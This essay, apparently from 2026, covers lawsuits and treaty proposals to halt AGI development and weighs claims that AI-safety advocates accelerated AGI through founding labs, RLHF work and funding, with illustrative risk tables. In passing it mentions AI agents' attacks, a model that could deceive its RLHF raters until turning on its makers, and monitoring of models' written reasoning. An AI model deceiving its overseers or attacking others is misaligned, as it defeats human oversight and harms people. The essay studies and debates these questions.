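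The courts may have had the most effect so far. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that OpenAI afterwards said it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The reason may have been its agents' attacks in the summer or Florida's motion. Florida was suing mainly over harm to children and had asked for oversight rather than a halt, so the organisations that want a halt can claim little credit for the pause. Eight other states are seeking an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. In practice, such an order could come close to what ControlAI wants.

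### Objections to a halt

One objection is that nobody could enforce a halt. MIRI answers that governments can track the chips, because few companies make them and training needs so many in one place. This is a good answer for today's methods, but a weaker one if training comes to need much less computing power, if developers can spread a training run over many small sites, or if important research needs few chips. The draft treaty would therefore require supervision of clusters as small as the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. This could work, but it would mean inspecting thousands of businesses and universities and banning some kinds of research.

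People also object that China would go ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States had to reach superintelligence first. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) summarises the reply of MIRI's Rob Bensinger, who wanted the United States to lead an international alliance for a halt instead. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building it first. In Katja Grace's terms, this is a suicide race, which a country should stay out of even if its rival takes part. But staying out does not save anyone if the rival builds a superintelligence, so MIRI's treaty needs China from the start.

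The lawsuit has no such answer, since it would bind only five American companies. Chinese labs could probably catch up with the frozen American models within about a year, and would then have to advance without American work to copy. A longer freeze would reduce the danger only if the Chinese labs progressed much more slowly on their own or if the extra time helped the two governments reach an agreement.

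Athrappully quotes Mark Zuckerberg rejecting the view that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power". This is a fair objection to a plan in which one trusted lab or government builds superintelligence for everybody. Those who want a halt reply that nobody should have superintelligence. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* reprints a press release in which Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund argues that a handful of billionaire executives already hold too much power.

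A halt would still concentrate some power. The inspectors would know what every large computer was doing, and a government could abuse that knowledge. The lawsuit's threshold would also let each company keep using its own best model, so a weaker competitor could never catch up. The treaty's single limit for everyone would treat newcomers more fairly, at least in future training.

The benefits lost to a halt depend heavily on how long it lasts. At the present death rate, about 14 percent of people alive today would die during the 20-year halt ControlAI proposes. Under the simple rule for weighing delay, which counts only people alive today, if the risk of launching now is 20 percent, the halt has to lower it by about 13 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the risk is below about 14 percent, the halt can't be worthwhile under this rule even if it removes the risk entirely. If the risk is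 95 percent, lowering it by less than one point is enough.

MIRI's staff mostly think the risk is very high, and they care about future generations too, so the rule gives them no reason to hurry. They also expect other technology to keep advancing. One supporter pointed out that people could keep working on longer lives and space travel without AGI. Another answered that progress would then take decades, and that it would be hard to persuade anyone alive now to accept the wait.

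MIRI has also become pessimistic about the alignment research that was supposed to be done during a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares now think that humans at their current intelligence should not try to align a superintelligence. They would rather use the halt to make people smarter, perhaps by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. One reader of the strategy update objected that even the nicest person, given superhuman powers and millions of years of subjective time, might wipe out everyone else by accident. Another replied that if an enhanced human is too dangerous to trust, aligning a machine looks hopeless, and a temporary pause would only delay the disaster.

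## Whether the people who warned about AGI also sped it up

The campaigns for a halt target companies that some of the campaigners' friends and donors helped start. On 3 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable discussed AGI, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI (post reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023).

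Altman was partly teasing a critic, and joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding up AGI. Others make the accusation seriously, saying that the warnings drew founders and money to AGI, that safety research made AI more useful, and that worried engineers did capabilities work themselves. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one could be true without the others.

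### Warnings that attracted builders

Émile Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL paper, makes the broadest accusation in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024). Torres thinks there would probably be no race to build AGI without the people who warned about it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, where DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky's blog posts also persuaded Jaan Tallinn that AGI was dangerous, and Tallinn went on to invest in DeepMind and put $25 million into Anthropic.

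Most of the links are real, and each made the next more likely. OpenAI was founded partly to counter Google, which had bought DeepMind, and Anthropic was founded by people who had left OpenAI. If DeepMind had started two years later, the others might have too. But these links don't show how much the warnings sped up AGI. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens, and nobody knows how soon he would have found another investor.

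Some of the early encouragement to build AGI also came from enthusiasm rather than warnings. When Shane Legg first heard Yudkowsky in 2000, Yudkowsky still wanted to build a superintelligence quickly. The mailing list Yudkowsky started in 2001, where Legg also wrote, covered "strategies to accelerate the Singularity".

Torres concludes that governments should stop listening to the people who warned about AGI, and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain. A bad record is a fair reason to doubt somebody's judgement, but it is weak evidence about whether AGI is dangerous. Torres's argument also treats people who founded AI labs and people who want to close them as one group.

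The economist Tyler Cowen had made a similar charge in April 2023 in his Marginal Revolution post *EA, AI, and the rationality community*. He congratulated the movement on its influence and called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists in practice. He also argued that nobody takes a real interest in AI safety until AI makes progress. This claim is too strong, since Yudkowsky's circle worked on safety when AI could do very little, but it fits how politicians behaved before and after ChatGPT.

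Cowen was commenting on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, in which Habryka and Pace (2023) explained why they had closed a shared office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk and related causes. They thought their movement had played a substantial role in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They were quite uncertain, but would have felt better about a world with none of the three. They also thought that a lot of alignment research looked suspiciously like capabilities research.

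### How alignment research made chatbots usable

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model fresh from its first training only continues text. If someone asks it a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions as though it were writing an exam paper. RLHF helps turn it into an assistant:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
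2. A second network learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, r. It usually assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). If the scores are equal, that is 50 percent. If A leads by two points, it is 88 percent.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends that work. He wanted to train machines on people's judgements of the machines' actions because that seemed more practical than writing human values as a formula. He never expected the simple version to be enough. People can't reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand, and a machine that plans to turn on its makers can score well until it does.

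Christiano hoped for better methods than RLHF, in which AI systems would help people do the judging. These needed RLHF as a component, but before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that even RLHF would need too much human labour to be practical. His first project at OpenAI, in 2017, was unexpectedly successful. A team under Geoffrey Irving finished a version for language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and other OpenAI staff began using it in them.

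Christiano thinks his work on RLHF did little to hasten AGI. He argues that companies could have got nearly the same result by training models to imitate good answers, and would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He compares keeping AI unhelpful to slow its progress with lobbying against a simpler tax code so that people will hate taxes more. His "wild" guess is that his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

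Habryka found this very hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano gave more credit to the free, simple chat page. He also thought the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and would have noticed by the time GPT-4 came out.

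Their disagreement about the numbers shrank when they compared assumptions. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano accepted that and guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI one to four weeks closer. Habryka still thought each of those dollars would speed up AGI three to five times as much as the average dollar of AI investment, because more of the money would go to work aimed directly at AGI. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

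That possibility looks more serious now, after the enormous spending that followed. But if GPT-4 would have set off the same boom in March 2023, ChatGPT brought it forward by less than four months. That would be far too short a gap to justify treating the whole boom as an effect of ChatGPT, let alone of RLHF.

There is little evidence on how much RLHF itself contributed. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies to users. Habryka treated it as a test of the next-best alternative to RLHF, and thought it showed that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. But his argument relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. OpenAI's models also allow a comparison, because it trained one version of GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had rated highly and trained the successor with RLHF. Christiano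 thought the difference between the two was modest, but at least one user found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation than the earlier version.

Critics also cite OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, takes this as evidence against Christiano's claim about imitation. But OpenAI's main comparison was with ordinary GPT-3, which hadn't been trained on good answers, so it shows that training a model to be an assistant matters a great deal, not whether imitation would have worked nearly as well. The small model had also been trained to please the kind of people who were judging it. RLHF probably made ChatGPT better and easier to control, but nobody has shown that a chatbot without it would have failed.

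### Safety researchers who built the models

*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI over the past decade that the line between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Ngo worked at DeepMind before OpenAI, and admits that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. The best-known part of Ngo's account is Dario Amodei's decision to scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3, but the account includes all three labs.

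At OpenAI, several researchers who cared about alignment worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. The theory was that a model that could look things up would be more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Another OpenAI researcher from that time says he told everyone involved that the theory was obviously bad.

At DeepMind, Hassabis doubted that a machine could learn enough from language without some experience of the world. Irving, who came from OpenAI, argued that it could. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis had expected that approach to fail because it seemed too easy. He later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

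In its first paper, Anthropic presented a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment" and argued that researchers could now study alignment directly because capable general-purpose models existed. Ngo points out that the company was building an assistant in order to have something to align. Both descriptions are accurate, so it is hard to say whether this was alignment research or capabilities research.

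The history weakens the common excuse that somebody else would have done such work anyway, because that somebody was often another worried researcher. Suppose three teams led by worried people would build a usable chatbot in months 0, 2 and 4, and the first team with no interest in safety would build one in month 24. If only the first team holds back, the chatbot arrives two months later, and if only the second or third does, nothing changes. Each team can truthfully say that holding back alone would delay the chatbot by at most two months, but if all three hold back, the delay is two years.

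Some researchers also argued that faster progress now would make the later stages safer. If chips and methods aren't fully used, they create an "overhang" of unused capacity that somebody can later use to make a sudden jump. Suppose the world's supply of AI chips doubles every year. If AI learns to do AI research two years earlier, only a quarter as many chips are available to run the automated researchers, so the explosion that follows should be slower and leave people more time to respond.

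The overhang argument works only if early progress doesn't itself lead to more chips, and after ChatGPT it led to many more. Ngo remembers Altman making the argument in 2022 or 2023, and remembers being shocked when he later heard that Altman planned to raise vast sums for new chip factories. Ngo also complains that people used the argument to defend speeding up whatever they were working on, and assumed that something else would hold progress back.

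Other people did hold back their findings. MIRI kept its research private. An independent researcher known as Janus knew more than a year before most of the field that models solve problems better when they write out their reasoning, and did not publicise it widely. Ngo accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, then withdrew the accusation when readers told him that OpenAI had kept the results private for about six months.

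Jan Kulveit said in reply to Ngo that his research group in Prague had also kept ideas for improving language models to itself in 2023. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble raising money and keeping staff. Because ideas that people withhold rarely enter the public record, a history based on published work probably makes the movement look more reckless than it was. But the example of written reasoning suggests that keeping one idea quiet achieves little if others are about to find it. One person who urged another research group not to publicise the technique now doubts that doing so made any difference.

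Ngo doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He is more bothered that people who set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities may have done the opposite, and found convenient reasons not to notice. He calls this "pessimization", a tendency to bring about the reverse of one's stated goal. *“Pessimization” Is Just Ordinary Failure* objects that the usual reasons movements fail explain most such cases better.

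Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave the most useful reply to Ngo. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so if those choices made things worse, he ought to change what he does. But he didn't think Ngo had shown that they made things worse. Marks argued that any progress on alignment makes AI easier to sell, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He also thought things could be much worse, since today's models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and mostly don't do the damage they could. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of that to luck.

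Marks is right that a useful safety technique will almost inevitably help capabilities too, so it is hard to tell from the outside which work is worth doing despite that. A researcher who worked on the study *Safetywashing* also replied to Ngo. *Safetywashing* found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated strongly with general capability. A lab could improve its scores on those benchmarks just by building a more capable model.

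### How much sooner AGI may come

The estimates range from days to years, partly because they cover different things. All of them are guesses.

| Who guessed | What the guess covers | AGI brought forward by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano, 2023 | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| An online commenter, 2023 | Competition from Anthropic until mid-2023 | 3 to 5 months |
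| A reader of Ngo's history, 2026 | The whole safety community | 2 to 4 years at most |
| A reader of Habryka and Pace, 2023 | The whole movement | About 5 years |

A member of the team that runs LessWrong was surprised that anyone would put the figure as low as five years, because they had thought people believed it was 10 to 40. Habryka gave only a 3 percent chance that it was more than ten.

The usual reply to the larger estimates is that AI was advancing anyway. Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever would have worked on deep learning even if LessWrong had never existed, and gamers' purchases were already funding better graphics chips. Christiano points out that mainstream language researchers at Google invented the Transformer, and that Alec Radford's work on training one to predict large amounts of text had nothing to do with alignment. But Radford did that work at OpenAI, so critics of the movement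 can also cite it.

Believers' clearest contribution was their willingness to spend money on a goal that others thought silly. As a made-up example of how much time this might save, suppose better chips and methods together cut the cost of a given result by two-thirds each year. Believers willing to pay eight times as much as anyone else would get the result just under two years sooner, and those willing to pay a hundred times as much would get it a little over four years sooner.

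The gap would be longer if costs fell quickly only because believers were working to cut them. Even so, the example supports a gap of a few years better than one of several decades, because work that only believers will fund at first soon becomes cheap enough for sceptics to try. For much the same reason, Ngo rejects Karen Hao's claim that only OpenAI could have started the race.

### What the lost years were worth

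The harm from getting AGI sooner depends on what people would have done with the extra time. Suppose the movement brought AGI forward by x years, and each of those years would have removed a share u of the remaining risk. With the extra time, the risk would have been lower by the share

1 − (1 − u)^x

The table gives that share for some illustrative values:

| AGI brought forward by | u = 1% a year | u = 5% a year | u = 20% a year |
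|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 1 year | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 years | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| 5 years | 5% | 23% | 67% |

Suppose the risk is now 20 percent. If the movement brought AGI two years closer, and each of those years would have removed 5 percent of the remaining risk, the risk would otherwise have been about 18 percent. If it brought AGI five years closer, and each year would have removed 20 percent of the remaining risk, the risk would otherwise have been under 7 percent. Someone who counts only people alive today should also allow for the lives that earlier medical advances might save. For that person, under the simple rule for weighing delay, a lost year did harm only if it would have removed more than about 3 percent of the risk.

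Christiano thinks the years before 2020 were not worth much, because so few people were working to reduce the risk. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous. A reader of Ngo's history made a good objection, that AI companies will fix the faults customers and politicians can see, whenever those appear. The problems that are hardest to notice may need years of patient thought beforehand, and a company gains little by funding that work.

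The value of the extra time also depends on who would have used it. Much of the early work on AGI safety came from the movement accused of wasting those years. If the movement had never existed, AGI might have come later, but few people would have spent the extra time preparing, so u might have been close to 1 percent. If the same people had warned about AGI and researched safety without helping to build the labs, u might have been much higher. The charge is therefore stronger as a criticism of how they acted than as a claim that the world would have been better off without them.

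In 2026, people in the movement argued about its overall effect while discussing "capacity-building", which means recruiting and training people to work on catastrophic risks. One participant said that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of such efforts, they have probably done strong net harm so far. Habryka replied that anyone who counts the harms that broadly must count the benefits as broadly, including a long public record of altruistic concern about AI and a place for people to turn to when deciding what to do about it. He thought the benefits might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI, though he also found net harm quite plausible.

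The table also shows how large those benefits must be for the movement to have done more good than harm. Its other work must have cut the risk by a larger share than the years lost to acceleration would have. If two years were lost and each would have cut the risk by 5 percent, the warnings, safety techniques and laws that would not exist without the movement must together have cut it by more than 10 percent, which is possible. If five years were lost and each would have cut the risk by 20 percent, that work must have cut it by more than two-thirds, which few people would claim.

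An assessment of the movement has to allow for what would have happened without it, when counting both the harms and the benefits. If Google would have built large language models anyway, Hinton and Bengio might well have become alarmed by them without the movement too. The same question applies to safety research. In the comments on *The AI people have been right a lot*, one reader conceded that acceleration might outweigh the benefits of safety work, but argued that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, has made real progress and can identify some misalignment. A sceptic apparently doubted that the field would have started later or grown more slowly without the safety community.

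The balance of good and harm may be better for people who join the movement now. AGI is already well known, so another warning probably attracts few additional builders. Recruiting engineers is riskier. In 2025, for example, three people left Epoch AI, a research group that many in the safety community had seen as an ally, to found Mechanize. Habryka judges training programmes mainly by where their participants end up. He expects programmes to do harm if they lead to jobs where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, and to do good if they put people in a position to help others understand what is going on.

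### Evidence that could narrow the range

The most helpful evidence for estimating x would be company records showing when Google, Meta and others approved money for large language models, and which rival's results persuaded them. Lawsuits have started to make such records public. Willison quotes an email Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022, two months before ChatGPT, about a step meant to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. If OpenAI did discourage some competitors but alarmed others into spending more, an estimate has to include both effects. Investors' files from 2010 and 2021 could show whether anyone else was ready to fund DeepMind or Anthropic.

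An experiment could settle part of the argument between Christiano and Habryka. Researchers could take a language model of about GPT-3's ability, train one copy to imitate good answers and another with RLHF, and let ordinary people use both without telling them which is which. The experiment would be cheap today and would show how much RLHF improved the product, though not how much of ChatGPT's success came from being free and easy to use.

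Career records could show how many people joined the labs to work on safety but ended up working on capabilities, and how quickly the labs replaced them when they left.

The usefulness of the lost time, u, is harder to measure. Researchers could apply the best safety methods of 2018, 2022 and 2026 to the same current model and compare how often it misbehaves with each. This would show roughly how much each period of research helped with faults people can already see, but not with faults that appear only in stronger systems.
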